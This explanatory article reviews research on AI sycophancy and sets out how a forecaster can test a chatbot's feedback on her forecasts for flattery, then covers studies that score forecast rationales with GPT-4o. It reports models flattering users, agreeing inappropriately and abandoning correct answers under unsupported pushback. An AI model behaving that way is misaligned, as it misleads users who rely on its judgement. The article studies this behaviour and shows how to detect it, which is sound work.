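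The newest models still seem to flatter people. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than normal after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on it", although both phrasings reveal which answer the user prefers. Parikh suggests that the newer models are responding to the form of the sentence and still defer to the user's preference.

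The "maybe?" result arises at least partly because a model can truthfully agree that Luna *might* be better and also that Willow might be. This explanation applies less to "Should I go with Luna?", where the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was smaller but still appeared in nearly every model.

Someone who tests a chatbot with "This is a good forecast, right?" may thus be reassured when it answers "no", and trust it too much afterwards. People who want an opinion on their own work seldom ask that way. They might say "I've just finished this forecast and I'm quite proud of it", which is much closer to "I've settled on Luna".

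A yes-or-no answer can't show a model moving part of the way towards the user, and evaluations of forecasts are full of such partial moves. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured them on 349 claims about subjects such as nutrition, history and politics. For each claim they generated about 32 messages from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no opinion, and sent these to 18 models. Two LLM judges then estimated how probable each user seemed to think the claim was, and how probable each reply made it sound. The researchers fitted a line for each claim:

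log-odds(reply) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(user)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The constant *a* accounts for the model's own assessment of the claim, and the slope *b* measures how much its reply shifts with the user's opinion. The Pander Score is the average slope times 100, so a model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0.

Take a claim that a model would treat as a coin toss if the user had no opinion, and suppose the user sounds 90% sure of it. The slopes that Botas and colleagues report imply these replies on average:

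| Model | Pander Score | Probability the reply would express |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 65% |

These scores come from conversations in which the user wanted an answer. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model went along with the user more. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70, which would turn the coin toss in the same example into 82%. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the claim's truth clearly mattered, because nobody expects a model to object when helping prepare one side of a debate.

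For Ann, the difference is between "What do you think of my forecast?" and "Turn my forecast into a newsletter post." When she asks for a post, she takes her 80% for granted. If the model writes it without comment, she may read the polished version as a sign that the model found no fault, even though she never asked it to look for any.

### Warmth and what the model knows about the user

A friendlier model may also be less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

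The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and to 12.1 points when they also added emotional context. Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on cold, direct replies to check whether any retraining would have this effect. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which points to warmth as the cause. The models tested are now old, and GPT-4o was the most capable of them, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

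Apart from the smallest, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a model that scores high on such tests may still go easy on a user. A model can criticize Ann's base rate politely, but a user who asks for an encouraging tone may get less criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues saw signs of the same trade-off when they only instructed a model to be warm.

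Many chatbots now remember their users, which can also make them more likely to agree. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited a model to agree with something doubtful, and tried them on 14 models. They labelled each claim in advance so that agreeing with a sound claim would not count as a failure. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

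The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% of those that signalled a lot. A forecaster who writes "I'm confident in this one, just a quick sanity check" is signalling little openness, which makes inappropriate agreement more likely.

### Counting sycophantic replies in real conversations

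Researchers designed the messages in all of these experiments to elicit sycophancy. The best figures for ordinary use are in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly, and praised ideas in proportion to their merit.

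The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude, twice the rate when they didn't. Anthropic thinks that pushback, combined with a one-sided account, makes it harder for the model to stay neutral. A forecaster's rationale is also one-sided, and an author who replies "I think you've missed my main point" is pushing back.

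In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information to judge.

The 9% figure is uncertain because the grader was itself a Claude model and staff checked only a small part of its work by hand. Anthropic also left out questions that asked for objective information or for opinions in general terms, so the count would have missed most requests to review a forecast about a bill. The figure also doesn't measure how often Claude flattered the people who deserved criticism. If most users had sensible plans, few conversations called for criticism, and 9% of all conversations could be a large share of those that did.

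### What counts as sycophancy

Some researchers doubt that these numbers measure one thing. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found five methods of measuring sycophancy but no agreed definition of it. The methods ranged from giving the user an invented identity to asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" might be sycophantic, or it might change its answer after any interruption. Flattery also depends on how people perceive it, which none of the reviewed studies measured. Unless a study measures this, Batzner and colleagues recommend a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

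Parikh's results give this objection some force. Asking "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with one phrasing of the neutral question, and by about 1 point compared with another. The same models could therefore look strongly resistant to leading questions or nearly unaffected by them, and readers who saw only the headline figure could not tell which neutral question it was based on.

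Later studies answer part of the objection. Li, Barry and colleagues define sycophancy in a way that separates it from politeness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only when the claim did not deserve it, and their automated grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 replies. Botas and colleagues compared their judges with people recruited online, and the two groups' ratings of how much support a reply expressed had a correlation of 0.77. But these people were rating replies to somebody else, so their ratings don't measure whether Ann would feel flattered or become more confident in her 80%.

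The studies also don't measure how people would have responded to the same messages, so their figures can't show that models flatter more than people do. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people regularly soften hard truths and tell white lies to avoid conflict, so a colleague who received Ann's forecast might have praised it as well. Ann doesn't need a human comparison to find out how much the reply depends on the way she asked. She can compare the model's replies to different versions of her request, as Parikh did and as Sharma and colleagues had done before him.

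### How much of this applies to forecasts

None of these studies was designed to test forecasts. Parikh asked about personal choices, and Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with known answers. The seven subjects in the Pander Score do not include forecasting, though Botas and colleagues used "AGI by 2030" as an example when they checked that their judges were consistent. The closest is the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which one of five message categories concerned the user's own work. Karvetski and colleagues did have models read thousands of real forecasts, but the models were filling in a list of reasoning patterns rather than giving the forecasters an opinion.

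The effect probably runs in the same direction for forecasts. Agreement rose with a stated preference in 105 of 106 models and with a user profile in 14 of 14, and there is no obvious reason forecasts would be an exception. The size of the effect may differ, because both options in Parikh's experiment were defensible and a model had no strong reason to disagree with the user. A plain error in a forecast, such as Ann's base rate, gives it a reason, and a good model may well mention the error however proud she sounds.

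Flattery could be worse where a rationale contains no such error and the dispute is over how much weight to give each consideration. A model asked whether 80% is too high for a bill with a popular sponsor and a crowded calendar can defend 80% or 60% equally well, and the outcome won't be known for months. If Ann's enthusiasm tips the reply towards 80%, she will find no false sentence in it, and it will look like an honest judgement.

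## Writing the request and testing the reply for flattery

Ann wants a model to check her forecast that the housing bill has an 80% chance of passing this year. She could paste in her rationale under a message like this:

> I've just finished this forecast and I'm quite proud of it. I'm confident about the 80%, so just a quick sanity check!

Or she could open a new conversation, switch off the chatbot's memory of her, and write:

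> Below are a forecasting question, its resolution criteria, and a forecast with its rationale. First list any errors in the facts, arithmetic, choice of base rate or reading of the criteria. For each, quote the sentence, explain how to check it, and say whether correcting it would raise or lower the probability. If there are none, write "none found". Then say whether the probability is too high, too low or about right.

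The longer request omits the author's identity and her opinion of the forecast, and it asks for specific errors before a verdict. Experiments support some of these choices well, but others rest on little more than common sense.

### Leaving out the author and her opinion

The best-supported way to reduce flattery is to ask a question instead of stating a view. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell*. They took 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of increasing confidence, from a bare claim to "I believe that" and "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two LLM judges scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults. Replies to questions scored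 close to zero. Scores were higher for statements and rose with the user's stated confidence.

Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since a person who only asks a question gives the model no opinion to agree with. A second experiment mostly avoided this problem because the user stated a view every time and only the handling of the message changed.

| How the model handled the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy (lower is better) |
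|---|---|
| Replied as usual | 1.13 |
| Replied "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| Rephrased it as a question, then replied | 0.16 |
| Replied to a question that another model had made from it | −0.55 |

The figures are on the scale of the study's statistical model, where zero is the average across conditions. Telling a model not to flatter reduced flattery, but rephrasing the user's opinion as a question reduced it more.

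Ann can't make her request quite that neutral, because the 80% is itself a stated view. She can still ask whether it is "too high, too low or about right" without revealing which answer she hopes for.

Stating an opinion tentatively is no substitute for leaving it out. In Parikh's experiment, models agreed more after a tentative "maybe?" than after a confident "right?". He also tried "I'm leaning toward Luna" on the models he tested in July 2026. Of the 17 that resisted "right?", 15 agreed with this statement at least as often as with a neutral question. These results fit poorly with those of Dubois and colleagues, who found that sycophancy rises with confidence, though they scored whole replies and Parikh allowed only a yes or a no. Both studies favour saying nothing about how sure the author is.

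There is less evidence for hiding the author. Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before replying, and estimated sycophancy fell only from 1.42 to 1.19. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73 on the same messages. But "the user" is still the person the model is replying to, so the change barely hid the author. Writing "a forecast" instead of "my forecast" hides the author more thoroughly and takes no extra effort. Ann should also delete phrases in the rationale that identify her as the author, such as "I've followed this bill for months". Saying that a rival wrote the forecast would be a mistake in an ordinary request, because it hints that she would welcome criticism.

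### Starting without a history

Earlier conversations may still affect a new one if the chatbot has a memory of its users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

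The researchers gave each model the accounts alone, after a student's chat history, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model wrote from that history. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the researchers added each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With chat history | With memory profile |
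|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile did far more harm than the long history it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. Adding unrelated old conversations about facts and writing tasks, with nothing personal in them, also raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

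GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no clear effect, so the problem may be shrinking. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues still found it in their later profile experiment. Ann should turn memory off, or use a mode that ignores it, before she opens the new conversation.

### Asking for errors before a verdict

Each sentence in a model's reply depends on the ones before it. If the reply opens with "This is a strong forecast", the rest will probably support that judgment. Asking the model to list the forecast's errors first makes this less likely.

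It also gives Ann something to check. If the objection is that her four-fifths counts only bills that reached a final vote, she can look up how many bills die in committee. A score of "7 out of 10" can't be checked this way. An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives this some indirect support. Participants rated examples with help from an AI, and they were more accurate when shown the AI's search results and the evidence it selected, because this best helped them decide when to rely on the AI. Most other ways of presenting the help did not improve their accuracy.

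A model told to "be brutal" will find faults, but it may find them in any forecast. Suppose Ann fixes her base rate, lowers her forecast to 15% and submits it again. The model might reply that she leans too heavily on historical averages and underrates political momentum. If she had ignored the historical averages, it might have criticised her for that. When sound and flawed forecasts both receive five objections, Ann learns as little from hers as she would from praise that everybody gets.

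Parikh found that newer models agreed less after "right?", which is a mild version of this problem, since the drop can't have been about the merits of the name Luna. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a related danger. A model that has become less willing to give in to users may also become worse at changing its answer for good reasons.

A request for "the five biggest errors" raises the same concern, because a model can satisfy it only by listing five. It is better to leave the number open and allow the answer "none found".

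### Five tests

Ann can't tell whether a reply is flattery by how rigorous it feels. In experiments that Cheng (2025) reports, people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more, and became more convinced that they were in the right. A better test is to change something that should not affect the verdict, or something that should, and see whether the verdict changes.

1. Repeat the same request in several new conversations and measure how far the verdicts spread.
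2. Change only the stated author, from "my forecast" to "a stranger's forecast". The resulting change in the rating is a framing effect, because the text of the forecast has stayed the same.
3. Submit the opposite forecast with a mirrored rationale, and see whether the model approves of both.
4. Plant known errors and count how many the model finds.
5. Object to the verdict without offering new evidence, and see whether it moves.

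The repetition test comes first because the other tests compare replies, and replies vary by chance. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) measured this variation in a forecasting system built on a small model. Two runs on the same material gave probabilities that differed by 0.06 on average, even though each probability was the median of five attempts. Results from large samples vary too. When Parikh repeated part of his experiment on 91 models, the measured effect of "right?" changed by 4 points on average, although each figure was based on about 160 replies to each wording.

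Suppose a model's ratings of Ann's forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Two ratings of the same text will then differ by more than a point over a third of the time, so one kind reply to "my forecast" and one harsh reply to "a stranger's forecast" are weak evidence of flattery. If she collects ten ratings under each wording and the wording has no effect, there is less than a 1% chance that the two averages will differ by more than a point.

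Changing the author also needs a control, because any edit to a prompt can move the answer. When *The Corroboration Illusion* tests misleading news, it also adds harmless articles to see how far extra reading alone moves the forecast, and counts only the effect beyond that. Ann could likewise make an edit unrelated to authorship, such as replacing "Below is" with "Here is". If this moves the rating as much as changing the author does, the model is sensitive to wording in general.

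For the mirror test, Ann writes a second forecast in the same style and at the same length, but gives the bill a 20% chance. She might cite the crowded calendar and the fact that four-fifths of the bills in committee last year died there. Praise for the writing in both versions could be fair, as could praise for the reasoning if both were sound, but 80% and 20% can't both be "about right". If Ann gets that reply to both, she can't rely on either. If one version gets a better reply, she still has to ask why, since the two rationales may not be equally good. Here the 20% forecast uses the better base rate, so a better reply to it would be justified.

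Planted errors come closest to testing whether the model can do the work at all. Ann could take a forecast she trusts and make three changes:

- Replace the base rate for bills in committee with the one for bills that reached a vote.
- Multiply a 90% chance by an 80% chance and write 85%, when the answer is 72%.
- Treat approval by one chamber as enough, when the criteria require the bill to become law.

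The model can catch the last of these only if the request includes the criteria. The multiplication slip is probably the easiest to catch, so a model that finds it may still miss a bad base rate.

She should also submit the unaltered forecast and count the false alarms. Suppose she plants 30 errors across ten forecasts. Given a neutral request, the model finds 21 of them and raises 6 objections to the unaltered versions. Told to "be brutal", it finds 24 and raises 45. The harsher request produces three more correct detections and 39 more objections to the unaltered versions. Nearly all of those objections may be wrong, but some could identify real errors that she had missed, so she has to read them before she counts them as false.

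The objection test is the easiest to misread, because a second look sometimes improves an answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model maths and medical questions, then told them their answers were wrong. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Three-quarters of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but the study calls all of them sycophantic.

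When the objection came in the same conversation as the answer, the models changed right answers to wrong ones in 3.5% of the maths cases but, going by the published counts, in more than a quarter of the medical ones. A forecast is more like a medical question than an algebra problem because the model has no calculation to rely on. The models tested are old, so the rates may be lower today.

Fanous and colleagues also tried stronger objections, which added a claim to authority, then a justification, and finally an invented citation with an abstract. Objections with the invented citation caused the most changes from right answers to wrong ones. Ann should therefore state her objection without support, because an argument may give the model a good reason to change its verdict.

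Objecting to the rating in both directions helps reveal flattery. Ann replies "I think that's too harsh" in one copy of the conversation and "I think that's too generous" in another. If the rating rises in the first copy and falls in the second, the model is changing its rating to agree with her. If it falls in both, the lower ratings may reflect a real problem that the first reply missed.

### An invented example

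Suppose Ann has a set of sound forecasts and makes a flawed copy of each by planting errors. She submits each forecast to the model in a new conversation, sometimes as her own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and averages the ratings out of 10. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stated author | Sound forecasts | Flawed forecasts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 8.6 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
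| A stranger | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Difference | 1.6 | 2.9 | |

When she claims the forecasts as her own, the ratings rise by 1.6 points for the sound ones and 2.9 for the flawed ones, an average framing effect of 2.25 points. This shrinks the gap between the two groups' ratings from 1.8 points to 0.5.

The smaller gap between sound and flawed forecasts is a bigger problem than the higher ratings. If the model added 2.25 points to its rating of everything its user wrote, Ann could correct for this by subtracting 2.25. But subtracting 2.25 from her actual ratings gives 6.35 for sound forecasts and 5.85 for flawed ones, which are still only half a point apart.

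Chance variation makes this worse. Suppose individual ratings follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If Ann picks one sound and one flawed forecast at random and presents both as a stranger's, the sound one gets the higher rating about 94% of the time. If she presents both as her own, that falls to about 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Ann should use the stranger's version because it separates good forecasts from bad ones, even though its ratings are not necessarily the "true" ones. The model might rate strangers' forecasts too low, and a sound forecast might deserve more than 7.0.

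### Whether feedback improves forecasts

A model can pass all five tests and still not make its user's forecasts more accurate, because the user may ignore a correct objection or overreact to it. Testing whether the model improves forecasts requires a trial that compares the accuracy of people who get its help with that of people who don't.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, which dates from November 2023. The researchers randomly gave participants one of three chatbots and asked them to predict six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of the year. Two chatbots ran on GPT-4-Turbo. One had instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, and the other was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got a much weaker model that was told not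 to make forecasts. The analysis covered 991 people who had used their chatbot at least once.

| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, good advice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, deliberately poor advice | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The errors are on a common scale so that flights and exchange rates count equally. Over all six questions, the good assistant reduced the error by 24% and the deliberately poor one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, had a large influence on the result. The hash rate measures the computing power on Bitcoin's network, and some participants may have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the poor one. Schoenegger and colleagues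 had not planned to leave it out, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

Surprisingly, even the poor assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly for forecasts, it overestimated the month's sea arrivals in Europe across the Mediterranean by 471%, and its answers to all the other questions were also too high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that a biased estimate can be better than a guess when people know little about the subject. Most people have no idea how many aircraft are flying on a given day, for example, and the assistant's estimate was only 46% too high.

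If the simpler explanation is right, the benefit came mostly from getting a forecast, not from criticism. Participants could ask the assistant for feedback on their own forecasts or ask for its forecast and copy it, so the trial can't separate the two effects. It also can't show that using a model is better than using none, because the control group had one too. Schoenegger and colleagues concede that their assistants could have made people forecast worse than they would have alone, though they think this unlikely.

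Making individual forecasts more accurate may not make the group forecast more accurate. The median forecast of people with the poor assistant was more accurate than the control group's across all six questions, but less accurate without the Bitcoin question. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes another experiment in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

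A more recent pilot is closer to what Ann is doing. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had teams of three forecast live Polymarket questions with or without a language model, then grouped the people who had a model by how they used it. The table shows their Brier scores (lower is better).

| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
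| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models on their own | | 0.055 |

The nine people who used the model to check a guess did far worse than people who had no model. According to Ming, they used it to support their reasoning instead of challenging it. Research on flattery would suggest this result, but nine people are too few to rely on. Ming also defined the groups after watching how people worked, so those who sought confirmation may have been worse forecasters from the start. She calls these comparisons descriptive, not causal.

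Weighted by group size, the scores of people with access to a model averaged about 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of people without one. Even this comparison is shaky, because Ming does not say whether she assigned teams at random. The scores within groups also varied surprisingly little for people who each answered only ten questions.

Thirty other people in the pilot used a model that withheld answers and prompted them to reason. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of the other participants. But they rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 out of 10, so such a model may be hard to sell.

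*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked outside the laboratory for the influence of models and found no sign that their biases had passed into forecasts on Metaculus. Forecasters there are experienced and care about calibration, so other people may be easier to sway. The paper concludes that a randomized experiment, in which only some forecasters get AI help, would give stronger evidence.

To isolate the effect of feedback, such an experiment would have everyone write a forecast first, give half of them a model's criticism without a probability, and then let everyone revise. Ann can run a rougher version on herself by writing down her probability before and after each review and scoring both when the question resolves. If the reviews typically change her probability by ten points, she will need a hundred or more resolved questions before the comparison is very informative.

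## Scoring a rationale pattern by pattern

Ann can use her tests to check whether a model's verdict depends on how she asks for it, but not whether forecasts that get better verdicts are more accurate. In the most direct test of that link so far, Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o read 55,463 rationales from the IARPA tournament.

They had the model look for sixty patterns in the text of each forecast, rather than give an overall judgment of it. They then used the outcomes of the questions to decide how much each pattern should count.

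### Sixty patterns and one rationale

Karvetski and colleagues call these patterns Explanation Quality Markers and drew them from research on judgment, the tournament's training materials and earlier studies of rationales. They gave each one a name and a short description, and predicted in advance whether it would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. *Inside View*, for example, means that the forecaster looks only at the case at hand and ignores how similar cases turned out, and the researchers expected it to go with worse accuracy. Other patterns concern the sources a forecaster cites, the time left before the deadline, agreement with teammates and the kinds of verb in the text.

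GPT-4o scored all sixty patterns in a single call for each rationale. It gave a 0 for no evidence of a pattern, a 1 for partial or mixed evidence and a 2 for clear evidence. The prompt included a description of each pattern but no worked examples. Scoring the whole set cost about $400, or less than a cent per rationale.

Suppose Ann submits her 80% forecast for the housing bill with this rationale:

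> Four-fifths of the bills that reached a final vote last year passed, and this one has a popular sponsor. It will definitely get through.

A careful scorer might mark six of the patterns like this:

| Pattern | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | 2 | She takes a base rate from last year's votes |
| Fact Based | 1 | She gives one figure that a reader could check, then a bare assertion |
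| Timing | 0 | She never mentions how much of the year is left |
| Extreme Confidence | 2 | She writes "will definitely" |
| Confirmation Bias | 2 | Both of her points favour the bill, and she looked for none against it |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 1 | The text and the number both favour passage, but "definitely" is stronger than 80% |

She gets full marks for *Statistical Reasoning* even though her base rate is the wrong one for a bill in committee. The description covers any use of past data, whether or not the data fit the case.

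### How the outcomes set the weights

To connect the patterns with accuracy, Karvetski and colleagues needed a score for each forecast that would not depend too much on how hard the question was. They compared every forecast with the local crowd median, which is the median of the previous eleven forecasts that other people had made on the same question:

Brier difference = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

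A positive difference means that the forecaster beat the crowd. The average difference in the tournament was −0.04, and 43% of forecasts beat the crowd.

The next step was a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which the pattern scores best predict the Brier difference. Ten of the sixty patterns hardly ever appeared, so the researchers dropped them. With fifty left, an ordinary regression would give some patterns a weight just because they happened to coincide with good forecasts in this data. The version they used, called LASSO, guards against this by penalising every weight. It chooses the weights that minimise

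(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of the weights' absolute sizes)

The larger λ is, the more useful a pattern has to be to keep any weight, and patterns that add little get a weight of exactly zero. The researchers chose λ by testing values on held-out data. They also split the 368 questions into five groups and predicted the Brier differences in each group with weights fitted on the other four, so a question's outcome never influenced the scores of forecasts on that question. A rationale's composite score is its predicted Brier difference.

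Nineteen patterns kept a weight. *Forecast and Rationale Align* had the largest positive one, at 0.023, and *Extreme Confidence* the largest negative one, at −0.019. *Confirmation Bias* had −0.010. Each weight is the change in the predicted Brier difference when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation. Suppose Ann's rationale is one standard deviation above average on *Extreme Confidence* and *Confirmation Bias*, one below on *Forecast and Rationale Align*, and average on everything else. Starting from the regression's average of −0.045, her composite is

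−0.045 − 0.019 − 0.010 − 0.023 = −0.097

She should therefore expect to trail the crowd by about twice as much as the average forecaster does.

To score a forecast out of 10, a model has to decide both what the text contains and how much each thing matters. Here GPT-4o decided only what the text contained. The prompt described the author as "a forecaster", so there was no user to flatter. If GPT-4o was equally lenient towards everyone on some pattern, that did little harm, because the regression uses only the differences between rationales.

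People who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast, a pattern the researchers call *Wallowing in Uncertainty*, were slightly more accurate, although the researchers had expected them to be less accurate. *Causal Reasoning* appeared in 77% of rationales and *Statistical Reasoning* in only 19%. The regression gave *Causal Reasoning* a small negative weight, although many people writing a rubric would reward a clear causal story. Still, of the 36 patterns with a clear relation to forecasters' accuracy, 34 pointed in the direction the researchers expected.

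When two patterns overlap, LASSO tends to put the weight on one of them and leave the other near zero, so reading the individual weights as advice would be a mistake. *Fact Based*, for example, has no weight in the composite even though it is one of the better single predictors of accuracy. *Inevitable or Impossible*, which means calling an outcome certain or impossible, has a positive weight of 0.011. Its description is nearly the same as that of *Extreme Confidence*, so the two weights only make sense together.

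The study also leaves open whether it is necessary to score each pattern separately and combine the scores. Karvetski and colleagues compared the composite with older software and human readers, but not with an overall grade from GPT-4o.

### What older software could find in a rationale

Researchers had been looking for signs of skill in rationales for years before they could use language models. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The best wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks, compared with 47 for the worst. They also used more numbers, wrote more about the past, expressed more uncertainty and showed less emotion. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of good forecasters, and "there will be" of bad ones. A program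 given only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% when the groups were expanded to the top and bottom 1,000, because they then included many people of middling skill.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) started instead from the theory that good forecasters use comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that supply a base rate. They trained a program to recognise such reasoning from words like "average", "last" and "year". In the IARPA tournament, forecasters whose rationales scored higher on this measure tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. Accuracy also had a correlation of 0.28 with the use of conflicting arguments, which they measured with other software. Both correlations were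 lower, at 0.18 and 0.20, among people recruited through a website for paid online tasks.

In one season the forecasters also ticked a box to report whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers predicted accuracy less well than the crude program's analysis of their text did (correlations of 0.15 and 0.33).

To test this older approach fairly in the 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues combined the comparison-class program, the complexity software and a large set of word counts, and fitted the weights with the same LASSO procedure. The table shows the correlations with accuracy.

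| Method | Individual forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns scored by GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text analysis | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The second column covers people who wrote rationales for at least ten questions in a season. It compares their average pattern scores with their average accuracy, and the averaging removes much of the luck in single outcomes. This accuracy also covers the whole time each question was open, so it rewards people who updated their forecasts, whereas the first column uses only each person's first forecast on a question.

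GPT-4o's advantage is largest for individual forecasts. Word counts work fairly well on a person's collected writing, where habits repeat, but a typical rationale in the tournament was only 35 words long. A program that looks for "average" and "last" finds little in a text that short, while a language model can recognise a comparison with past cases in any wording.

### Bad forecasts are easier to spot than good ones

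A correlation of 0.19 is still weak, and the composite was informative mainly among the lowest-scoring forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by composite score into nine groups of equal size. Forecasts in the lowest group trailed the crowd by an average of 0.13, and those in the third-lowest by 0.04. After that the composite made little difference, with a gain of 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

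A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecast, but there is little reason to prefer a high-scoring forecast to an average-scoring one. The pattern for forecasters was similar but weaker, and accuracy kept rising somewhat through the middle and upper groups.

To gauge these gaps, suppose the crowd always has the right probability. A forecaster who differs from it then trails it, on average, by the square of the difference. A gap of 0.13 corresponds to a forecast 36 percentage points away from the crowd's, and a gap of 0.04 to one 20 points away. Forecasts in the lowest group may simply have been far from everyone else's.

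The composite may partly measure the forecaster's probability instead of the reasoning. GPT-4o saw both the probability and the rationale, which it needed to score the pattern with the largest weight, the match between the two. People who write "definitely" probably also give more extreme probabilities, which are penalized most heavily when they are wrong. Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of the prompt, but none hid the probability. They also didn't compare the composite with a much simpler rule, flagging any forecast that is far from the crowd. Until somebody does, the 0.19 is best treated as the value of reading a forecast and its rationale together.

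### Comparison with a track record

Karvetski and colleagues compared the composite with past results, which people usually look at to decide whom to trust, and with other signs of skill. They took the weights from one season, applied them to the next, and averaged the correlations with accuracy over three pairs of seasons.

| Indicator | Individual forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of patterns | 0.16 | 0.55 |
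| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The composite was the best available indicator of a single forecast's accuracy by a small margin, but a track record was clearly a better indicator of a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Someone choosing between two analysts who each have a year of resolved forecasts should compare their results and can probably ignore their written rationales.

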